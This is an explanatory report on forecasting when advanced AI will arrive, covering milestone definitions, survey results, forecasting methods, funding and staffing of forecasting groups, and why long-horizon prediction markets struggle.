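# Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive: why it has been neglected and what better forecasts are worth

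## What an AI timeline is and the argument that forecasting it is neglected

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing every job as well as a person or doubling the pace of science. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice of making such estimates back to the Dartmouth conference at which AI research began, where attendees answered a poll about future progress. A student weighing a six-year degree, or a foundation deciding how fast to spend its endowment, might choose differently if advanced AI were five years away than if it were fifty. Yet for decades hardly anyone studied the question full time. Since about 2014 a small group of researchers and funders has argued that the work is neglected, meaning that it receives little effort compared with its importance.

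### Naming the milestone

A forecast of the year advanced AI will arrive means little unless the forecaster defines what will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters require systems to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of a civilisation, though authors differ on how much change that takes. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026),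 in *Broad Timelines*, uses the term for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave it a 50% chance by 2047. For the similar-sounding "full automation of labor", the 50% year was 2116. Grace's team had found such a gap in an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Davey (2017) put it at seventy-five years in *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*. Grace told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in an interview, *How well can we actually predict the future?*,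 that the team had expected the two definitions to draw similar answers. So wording can make forecasts appear to disagree by seven decades. Grace also pointed out that people who speak of "human-level AI" often don't say whether they mean a machine that does a person's work for a person's wage or one that does it for a billion dollars an hour.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity, although software can spread much faster than wiring.

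Forecasters disagree about what makes a good milestone. In the discussion under *Broad Timelines*, a reader objected that people could argue for years over whether an AI "could take over from humanity", as they already do over whether AGI has arrived. Ord agreed that his threshold was vague but knew of no precise one that would suit his purpose, which was to find the deadline by which work on AI must have had its effect. If the milestone is a checkable one, such as AI able to do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, a planner must also forecast the time between that event and the deadline. The question also becomes one about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal reasons. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, goes further in Ord's direction and proposes that timelines should track what people can still do to shape the outcome, instead of what AI can do. Nobody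 can learn who forecasts well if predictions never clearly come true or false, but even an accurate forecast of a checkable milestone leaves the planner unsure of the deadline if the milestone is the wrong one.

### Why a forecast is a spread of years

People in the field will say in conversation that they have "a two-year timeline". The phrase is shorthand for a probability distribution over the years in which an AI milestone might arrive. Write F(t) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. The median is the year when F reaches 50%, and the 80% interval runs from the year when F reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%. The mode is the single most likely year, which can fall well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains that the mean is not a useful summary, because it is infinite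 or undefined if there is any chance that the milestone never arrives. The median is still defined as long as the milestone is more likely than not to arrive eventually.

Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with a reputation for early dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord's own distribution, for his own milestone, is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three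 to 100 years away.

Readers lose most of this when a forecast is reported as one number. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers later treated 2027 as a confident prediction. Some then compared the group's old most likely year with a new median, which made the change in its forecast look bigger than it was.

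### How people make forecasts

Sarma and colleagues describe the main methods. Surveys pool AI researchers' answers. Extrapolation extends a measured trend. For example, METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At 50% success, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Models of computing power and research effort estimate how much computation the milestone needs and when someone will be able to pay for it. The most influential of these, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020, starts from the computing capacity of the human brain. Panels and tournaments collect probabilities from specialists or from superforecasters, who are generalists whose forecasts on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions have scored exceptionally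 well. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* follow one possible course of events in detail.

A serious forecast defines the milestone, gives probabilities rather than just a year, and explains its method so that others can criticize it, and someone later scores it. The best early example is from chess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most other attempts to forecast AI did badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this was because the targets were vague; when they wrote, machine intelligence in general had no accepted rating scale like the one in chess.

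### The argument in four premises

The case for more forecasting work has four parts.

1. Many important decisions depend on when advanced AI arrives.
2. Few people do careful work on that question.
3. More work would reduce the uncertainty.
4. People with less uncertainty would make better decisions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues make nearly all of this argument in their opening pages, where they see "tremendous value in reducing uncertainty" about timelines and report that "little work has been conducted". The argument needs all four premises, and any one can fail while the others hold. The first fails if the best plan is the same whether AI comes early or late. The second may have been true in 2015 and false now. The third fails if the date can't be known in advance, in which case it is sensible that few people try to forecast it. The fourth fails if decision-makers ignore forecasts, or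 if publishing them does harm, for instance by setting off a race. The following sections cover the premises in order.

### The founding of AI Impacts

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument. The organisation says it turned to AI after realising how little anyone had researched or documented the relevant considerations, although many decisions depended on them. Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, based the project on two ideas, the first and third premises above. One was that the details of AI's arrival matter, since a society with seven years to prepare is in a very different position from one with seventy. The other was that evidence can improve guesses about those details. For example, researchers could track progress in parts of the field or estimate how much hardware is equivalent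 to a human brain.

A month later, *How AI timelines are estimated* (Grace, 2015) gave some evidence for the second premise. AI Impacts had listed every analysis it could find of when advanced AI would arrive, and the list was short even though the bar for inclusion was low. Grace attributed this partly to analyses the searchers had missed and partly to the world's neglect of the subject, which is a fair interpretation of thin evidence.

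The early research shows what AI Impacts meant by tractable questions. Some thinkers expected AI to leap ahead without warning, so Grace looked at how often other technologies had done so. Davey recounts that the first nuclear weapons made about 6,000 years of progress in explosives, at the earlier rate, in one step, and high-temperature superconductors made a similar jump of nearly 100 years. Most of the technologies she studied showed no jump, or one of 10 to 30 years. Grace concluded that we should not expect a big jump by default. Her findings are evidence about the shape of AI progress, gathered with few resources, but they do not by themselves narrow down when advanced AI will arrive.

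### Karnofsky's 2021 essay

In *AI Timelines*, published on 7 September 2021, Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He drew on several lines of evidence, many of them technical reports from Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive. Three of these lines of evidence included probabilities for AI itself.

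| Basis | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The last row comes from a report by Tom Davidson, who deliberately based his forecast only on how long people have tried to build such AI, how much they have invested, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. The survey row uses the answers on high-level machine intelligence from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Karnofsky noted that differently phrased questions had produced much later dates. For full automation of labour, the average respondent gave a 50% chance only after 122 years.

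In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco found Karnofsky's numbers reasonable given the reports behind them. But they objected that he had defined the milestone too loosely for anyone to check the forecast against events, and that he had not said how much weight each source carried. The weights matter because the sources were so uncertain. Cotra, for example, thought that a probability anywhere from about 2% to about 45% by 2036 might be defensible. Many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project held roughly Karnofsky's view in 2021, and by January 2026 his median for AI that matches top experts was 2035.

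Karnofsky wrote that no expert consensus contradicted or supported his claims, because they concerned topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them", which he called a scary fact. The questions ran across AI, neuroscience, growth economics, history and the theory of probability, and belonged to no obvious academic discipline. He thought AI researchers could not fill the gap alone. They did not seem to be thinking very hard about the matter, and he compared asking them when advanced AI would arrive to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the picture but forecasting is a different activity from building.

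Karnofsky's main point of comparison was climate science, which has a mature body of experts who check one another's work and broadly agree that the world needs to act. He imagined a sceptic who finds the claims about transformative AI too wild and the people discussing it too few and too alike, and who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have reached a similar consensus. He sympathised with most of this but rejected the conclusion that we should wait, for three reasons.

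The first was time. If greenhouse gas emissions had started to rise only recently and no climate science existed, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the field to form before cutting them. He also compared AI to a slower, higher-stakes version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the evidence was available early but did not fit any pattern that institutions knew how to handle.

His second reason was Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Karnofsky and his colleagues had asked AI researchers and economists to help them find a fatal flaw in their reasoning, but could not state their case precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote the technical reports and paid for outside reviews. If better critics existed and were not bothering to engage, he thought making the claims better known would get them to respond.

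The third reason was about standards of evidence in general. Someone who dismisses every idea that lacks an expert consensus will never be among the first to act on an important one. Karnofsky accepted some risk of deluding himself so that he could act early on important ideas.

All three are reasons to act on a rough forecast, but not reasons to pay for a better one. If a 10% chance by 2036 is enough to justify preparing now, a funder might sensibly spend the next dollar on preparation. The essay is strong testimony for the second premise. The closest Karnofsky came to supporting the third was describing his own experience with the technical reports. They turned vague impressions into claims that reviewers could test, but left him more convinced than before.

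Grace (2022) made the stronger claim that, for a person with general skills, working to understand the situation would probably do more good than any direct attempt to reduce the risk from AI. If advanced AI were five years away, she wrote, people should talk to the particular actors likely to build it and try to make systems much like today's safe. If it were twenty years away, there would be time for slower basic research, and if it were a hundred, for improving society's institutions in general. She argued that understanding is worth having even when it would not change the first step. Someone facing an unknown danger down a dark corridor would still want a light after working out that dragons and cliffs called for the same first move, because every later step goes better when one can see. This argument applies to much more than dates, and Grace worried that the word "forecasting" made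 people think only of dates. She too compared the effort with climate science, where a large number of researchers had worked for decades. For AI risk, she guessed that between ten and a hundred times as much labour went into intervening as into understanding, though she had not measured it carefully.

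## How much forecasting work is done

The equivalent of roughly 10 to 50 full-time workers are forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. Nobody has taken a proper census, so this estimate is based on staff lists, budgets and a fair amount of guessing. People who argue over whether the subject is neglected often quote much bigger numbers because they don't separate money for all kinds of forecasting, money for AI forecasting, and labour spent on forecasting the arrival date itself.

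### Money for forecasting in general

The largest figure in the argument comes from a critic of forecasting grants who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold. In 2026 the critic wrote that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good, had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The critic did not itemise the sum, but it is believable. Open Philanthropy alone had made 22 forecasting grants worth more than $26 million by spring 2024, and 31 worth more than $44 million by mid-2025.

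Three awards equal about half of that $44 million, and all three paid for platforms or methods. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus* (2026) lists a $5.5 million grant in May 2022 to Metaculus, a website where people post and score predictions, to develop its platform. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs experiments on how to forecast well, received about $6.3 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. In February 2025 it received another $10.08 million, also over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy made a much smaller grant, $150,000, for an FRI project specifically on AI, but that project brought together forecasters who disagreed about how dangerous AI is, which is a different question from when it will arrive.

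FRI's chief executive wrote in 2026 that most of its funding had gone either to AI projects, such as a standing panel of experts who forecast AI's progress and effects, or to automating forecasting research. So some of the money labelled "forecasting in general" went to forecasting AI, but much less went to forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

Commercial prediction markets are larger still. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best known, have each raised billions of dollars and handle tens of billions in trades a month. Much of that trading is on sport and the price of bitcoin, which doesn't help predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

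### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It said it would continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient gave no reason for the closure in its notice, but some people have inferred that it decided forecasting does not work.

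Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting programme while it was expanding overall. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, total giving rose by more than half in 2025 and the organisation planned to grow significantly again in 2026. It presumably closed the programme because it decided the programme should not exist in that form, not because it was short of money. Forecasting projects no longer have their own budget and must compete for funding with, say, AI safety research, which is a harder test.

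But we can infer very little about work on AI timing from the closure, because the fund had mostly paid for other things. Its list of supported work covers platforms and tools, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to promote forecasting in high-stakes decisions. The team had also asked for proposals for AI tools that help people reason, such as fact-checkers and argument analysers, and Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $8–10 million on that call. The largest grant to an AI forecasting group came after the fund had closed. It went to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, whose public list of donors and clients, *Funders*, includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is more than the $15.9 million that the Forecasting Fund reportedly granted in total in 2025, although Epoch's list does not give the new grant's period. Even the critic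 who gave the $100 million estimate, and who welcomed the closure, expected Coefficient to keep granting at least $5 million a year for forecasting.

### The groups that forecast AI

Epoch AI is the best funded of these groups whose figures are public. It began in April 2022, and when it published its *2022 impact report* it had 13 people, equal to nine full-time staff, and a single grant of $1.96 million. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, spent $5 million and raised $10.3 million (Epoch AI, 2026). Coefficient has granted it about $47.8 million since 2022, nearly half of that in the October 2026 award.

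Only some of this work is about timing. In 2022 Epoch described itself as a group "forecasting the development of transformative Artificial Intelligence". Its stated mission is now broader, to share information about the trajectory of AI and make sense of it, and most of what it publishes is data. In 2025 it published four interactive databases, 38 short data notes, 40 issues of a newsletter, and 14 reports and papers. Even two of the more forward-looking pieces are far from giving a date. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends trends in computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and works out what AI might then do in software, mathematics, biology and weather prediction. GATE models how automation and investment could reinforce each other across the whole economy, and Epoch says it still needs calibrating before it can produce realistic predictions. Three reports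 on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page from November 2026 cover how well new models do Epoch's own office tasks, an incident in which AI agents probed its website, and a new way to measure computing capacity for running models.

Still, someone has to collect the numbers that go into a forecast. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told Epoch AI that his team had used Epoch's index of model capabilities to set the rate of software progress in a forthcoming timelines model. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient, said that Epoch's reports had often supplied the parameter values for an updated timelines analysis that Coefficient was doing internally. An Epoch researcher who measures chip sales is therefore doing part of the work of forecasting timelines, but there is no clear way to measure how much.

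The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is the closest thing to a timelines organisation. As of December 2026 it has seven people. Lifland and Brendan Halstead specialise in forecasting AI capabilities and led work on its current model. Romeo Dean forecasts chip production, Thomas Larsen leads on policy scenarios, and Daniel Kokotajlo directs the organisation. The other two mainly handle management, operations and communications. The group's first tax filing shows total expenses of $226,188 (Siviq). By September 2025 it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project 2025).

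In its spring 2025 plans for that money, the team gave odds of 50–75% that each of four activities would be a priority in the second half of the year: war-game exercises for officials and companies, a policy playbook, blog posts, and meetings with policymakers and the press. It gave only 25–50% to improving its forecasts of timelines and related questions. It later built a new model, but even at the group most closely identified with AI timelines, much of the work goes into telling people about forecasts and how to respond to them.

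FRI formed in 2022. Its tax filing for 2024, again from Siviq, shows expenses of $2.29 million, up from $1.44 million the year before. More than a fifth of the 2024 spending, about $502,000, went to the forecasters who answered its questions. The filing also shows eight full-time employees and more than 20 part-time, academic and scientific collaborators. FRI's research that year included expert surveys on nuclear risk as well as AI, and a benchmark of how well AI systems can forecast.

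Many recent forecasts rely on METR's measurements of the time horizon. METR had about 31 staff in September 2025, and most of its work is testing what particular models can do and whether they are dangerous. The trend line that forecasters extrapolate is a by-product of that testing.

AI Impacts, the oldest of the five, has shrunk. In late November 2026 it had one researcher, Katja Grace, and two support staff, and it listed 18 past contributors, including Kokotajlo.

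Governments and AI companies mostly appear in this record as customers. Epoch has advised the UK's science department and the European Union's AI Office for a fee, and Google DeepMind has paid it for research and model tests. Some companies also do forecasting work themselves. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that colleagues were extending a method from a joint project with Epoch so that it could forecast dangerous capabilities, though he was not yet sure they would use it. Companies and intelligence agencies could be doing a substantial amount of this work internally, and outsiders would have no way to count it.

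### How many people work on timing

Staff lists and budgets don't separate work on AI timing from other work, so the last column of this table is a guess based on job titles and published output.

| Group | Began | Staff | Money | Perhaps working on timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2022 | 21 full-time (2025) | $5.0m spent (2025) | 3–8 |
| METR | 2023 | about 31 (2025) | no figure | 2–5 |
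| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | 8 full-time (2024) | $2.3m spent (2024) | 1–4 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 7 (2026) | $4.5m raised (2025) | 2–4 |
| AI Impacts | 2014 | 3 (2026) | no figure | 0–1 |
| Total | | about 70 | | 8–22 |

Academics, independent forecasters, analysts at funders such as Coefficient, and company and government staff add perhaps 5 to 25 full-time equivalents, a weaker guess than the others. That brings the total to between 13 and 47. The staff figures also come from different years, and Epoch has probably grown with its new grant. But even if the true number were double the top of the range, it would still be under 100.

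The number of people working on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depends mostly on whom one counts. Including every organisation that thinks hard about the course of AI would take in all 70 people in the table and many others, and the total would soon reach 100. One of those others is Forethought, a research group that studies how society should handle the arrival of very capable AI. It planned a budget of $4.1 million and about 13 full-time staff for 2026, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). If one counts only people whose main job is to build and update a forecast of the date, the total might not reach 20.

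### Compared with AI safety

A count in September 2025 found about 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and about 490 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total of about 1,100 is up from an estimated 400 in 2022. If 13 to 47 people work on timing, their number equals about 1% to 4% of that total.

The denominator is also unreliable. It counts people at organisations that work openly on AI safety. A researcher at one Berkeley centre pointed out that the count missed much academic work and several Chinese institutes, and that it listed 10 staff at his own centre when he would have said 18. The count also includes too many people in places. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, and a researcher at a Cambridge institute credited with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. EA Crux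 Project's *Safety Research & Resources* quotes a much larger estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks. If the denominator is 3,000 people, the share doing timing work falls to between 0.4% and 1.6%.

The same count can serve as a rough check, because it sorts organisations by what they do. Epoch is the only one listed under forecasting, with 25 people across the two lists, or a little over 2% of the people counted. The AI Futures Project is listed under advocacy. Grace guessed that the ratio of intervening to understanding was between ten and a hundred to one. If all 70 people in the table count as working on understanding, the ratio is about 15 to one, near the bottom of her range. For timing alone, it is between about 24 to one and, with the larger denominator, 230 to one.

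Nobody knows what share of the AI safety field should work on forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. Most fields need many more people to act on a forecast than to make it, so 2% is not obviously too small for one question about the future. At that share, forecasting dates has not taken a large part of the field's staff.

### Compared with spending on data centres

Epoch AI spent about $240,000 per full-time employee in 2025, and Forethought budgeted about $320,000. At those rates, the 13 to 47 people working on timing cost between $3 million and $15 million a year. AI companies now build data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. Even at $15 million a year, the price of a $10 billion data centre, at the bottom of that range, would fund all the work on timing for more than 650 years.

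Spending on forecasting would be tiny beside spending on construction even if the world did exactly the right amount of forecasting, because data centres cost far more than researchers. Investors also make their own forecasts. A company that commits $10 billion to a data centre has some view of how fast AI will improve and what customers will pay for it, and Epoch's clients include the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates. But these forecasts concern revenue and demand more than the arrival of transformative AI, and investors rarely publish them. Cost is no obstacle to doing more, since doubling the world's public effort on AI timing would take a tiny fraction of what the industry spends.

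### Person-years and talk

In 2022 a policy researcher at OpenAI argued that the field might already be putting too much effort into forecasting timelines. The researcher guessed that at least dozens of person-years had gone into this work, possibly hundreds or thousands, but admitted to not knowing the actual amount and invited correction.

An estimate of dozens of person-years is plausible. Three or four people working at AI Impacts from 2014 to 2022 would account for about 24 to 32, and the long reports from Open Philanthropy and the surveys would add more. Forecasting could still be neglected at that level, since the AI safety field put in about 400 person-years in 2022 alone. An estimate of thousands is much harder to support. Even 1,000 person-years over those eight years would have required 125 people working full time, far more than any staff list shows. The total could reach thousands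 only if it included time spent in conversation about the subject.

The time people spend discussing when advanced AI will arrive is a poor measure of how much serious forecasting work has been done. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, complained that people spend an "inordinately large amount of time" on whether one or another kind of advanced AI will arrive by 2028 or 2030. He may well be right, and they could have used that time for other things. But people who argue about the same few models aren't building new ones, and an evening's debate over whether Kokotajlo's median should be 2030 or 2033 produces no data, method or scored prediction. The critic of forecasting grants similarly added up the time spent on forecasting as a whole and got thousands of person-years, but that total includes the hours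 hobbyists spend on Manifold, which the critic also says are mostly play.

### Whether the work is still neglected

In 2015 the claim that AI forecasting was neglected was almost literally true. AI Impacts was a year old, and its list of existing analyses was short. By 2021 more had been published, especially the Open Philanthropy reports behind Karnofsky's estimates, but hardly any institutions worked on the subject. Of the five groups in the table, only AI Impacts existed then.

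Four have started since, and the number of people whose job touches on the question has grown from a handful to several dozen. Some of this growth replaced older groups that no longer exist. Forethought names three that did big-picture research of this kind: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team. Forecasting work also hasn't clearly grown faster than related work. Epoch's full-time staff rose from nine to 21 between 2022 and 2025, a factor of 2.3, while the AI safety field grew by a factor of about 2.8.

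Measuring AI progress has become a real field with tens of millions of dollars in funding, so AI forecasting as a whole is no longer neglected in the sense of being unfunded. But few people turn those measurements into a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, publish their reasoning and revise it. That narrower work is still neglected, and a lack of money alone does not explain why. The funding is also precarious. Coefficient supplied about 95% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount, so a change of mind at one foundation could undo much of the growth since 2022.

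One more person doing technical or policy work on AI safety adds about 0.1% to that field's labour, based on the 2025 count, while one more person working full time on forecasting when advanced AI will arrive would add between 2% and 8% to the labour on that question.

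## Why so few people do it

At least seven things keep people out of this work, and not all of them suggest that it is neglected. If everyone would benefit from a better forecast and nobody has much reason to pay for one, the world will do too little forecasting. But if forecasters never find out whether they were right, adding more of them may not help much, and a small field could be about the right size.

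### The subject has no academic home

University researchers build careers by publishing in a discipline, and forecasting when advanced AI will arrive doesn't fall within any single one. Karnofsky and his colleagues needed reviewers from several fields for their reports: machine learning researchers read the one on biological anchors, economists read the one on explosive growth, and specialists in probability read the one on semi-informative priors.

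Karnofsky doubted that the questions were the kind an academic field studies. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, and economists study why recessions happen. But the website FiveThirtyEight modelled who would win an election, and traders guess whether a price will go up. Forecasting AI is more like the election model or the trading. It borrows from several disciplines to answer one practical question, and an economist who worked on it for two years might have little to publish in an economics journal. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that climate science is an academic field that does a lot of forecasting. But climate forecasts come from physical models that scientists also use to explain the climate, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress.

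The situation has improved slightly. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published Grace's latest survey in October 2025. Two months earlier, METR (2025) described a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that questioned 10 superforecasters and eight "AI forecasting domain experts". The speciality now has a name, but few people work in it. Nearly all the groups that employ them are non-profits, and a student who wants to do a doctorate in AI forecasting still has no obvious department to apply to.

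### AI researchers are trained to build AI

AI researchers don't necessarily have the skills to fill the gap. As 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the best evidence of how much thought these researchers have given to timing.

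In October 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method explains that the team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about AI risk. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set numbers of years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

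The survey also randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions about human-level AI. One group of 1,714 people estimated when machines could do every task, and another group of 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation. The date for tasks was 2047. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the date for occupations should have been no later than that, but it was 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

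Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers as people had typed them. These are the medians:

| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
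| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The answers differ even within the column on tasks. People asked for a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, while people asked for a probability did not reach 50% until 40 years away.

The gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations has some innocent explanations. Only the people estimating tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people estimating occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. 80,000 Hours suggests that some may have pictured humans keeping a few roles, such as priest, although both versions told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage. Each group answered only one version, so the gap does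 not show that any individual gave inconsistent answers.

Still, none of this should move a considered forecast by seventy years. If thinking of one job that is hard to automate pushes the answer back by decades, then the people who estimated tasks had probably not thought about such jobs. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace's team reasonably took that figure as a sign that enthusiasts had not dominated the survey, but it also means that most respondents had never studied the question closely. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares them to people in opinion polls who form a view on the spot and so are easily swayed by wording. He points out that many of them work on things like computer vision or robot arms.

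The 2022 survey supports him. To keep the questions the same as in 2016, Grace's team left in some milestones that AI had already reached. Respondents thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although three judges agreed that it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, in the judges' view, reached five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

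Newer panels have made similar mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of questions, though later sets may be harder.

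A survey this large can also make the subject look better studied than it is, because someone who has only seen "AI experts say 2047" could reasonably assume that the experts have looked into it. Adamczewski found evidence that people report the survey's date for tasks far more often than its date for occupations. He combined the two versions of the question and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, although he had very low confidence that his way of averaging people's answers was better than the original one.

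### Distant forecasts earn little and get their score late

Someone who forecasts AI for 2050 may retire before finding out whether she was right, while someone who forecasts next month's inflation finds out soon. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so they can profit by correcting a wrong price. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, shows why this often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and a trader believes the true chance is 60%. She expects to make $0.10, a return of 20%. That is excellent if the market settles tomorrow. If it settles in five years, a bond paying 4% a year would earn her about 22% with far less risk, so she no longer has a reason to trade on what she knows.

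Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out who stays away. Let p be the price, q the trader's own probability, and b the amount that $1 invested elsewhere would become by the time the contract settles. The trader bets on the event only if

q > pb

and against it only if

q < 1 − (1 − p)b.

Money invested at 5% a year for ten years grows by a factor, b, of about 1.63. If the price is 50%, only people who put the chance above 81% will buy, and only people who put it below 19% will bet against. Anyone in between does better by staying out, so the price could stay at 50% even if every well-informed trader believed the chance was 30%.

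Prediction markets can also overstate the chance of unlikely events. Betting against a contract priced at 10 cents ties up 90 cents to win 10. Over two years at the same interest rate, that is worth doing only for someone who thinks the chance is below about 1%, so a trader who thinks it is 3% won't bet. A market on whether transformative AI will arrive within two years could therefore show a higher probability than most of its traders believe. For the same reason, the prices of very likely events stay too low. Page and Clemen checked this against more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets and found that prices were fairly accurate for events close at hand but biased towards 50% for distant ones. Their model leaves out the option of selling early, but that helps a trader only if the price moves in her favour first.

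Long-term prediction markets are rare. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, notes that contracts seldom run for more than a year, and proposes that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio so that they lose less by having it tied up. Long Bets, a website for long-range wagers whose winnings go to charity, did not solve this problem. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, judged the site dysfunctional after accounting for what the stakes could have earned in the stock market.

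The two largest platforms now pay interest on open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Too few long markets have settled since then to show whether this works, so Maresca simulated trading with AI agents in markets lasting either four days or two years. Without interest, the agents put 17% of their wealth into the two-year market. With interest, they put in 62%, close to the 75% they put into the four-day market. The longer wait reduced accuracy by only 0.72 percentage points without interest, and paying interest recovered about 83% of that loss. Page and Clemen had found losses of between 4.7 and 10.9 points in real markets, and Maresca takes the smaller loss as a sign that earlier work overstated the problem. But the agents had the same information at both horizons and may be more rational than people, and two years is short compared with most AI timelines.

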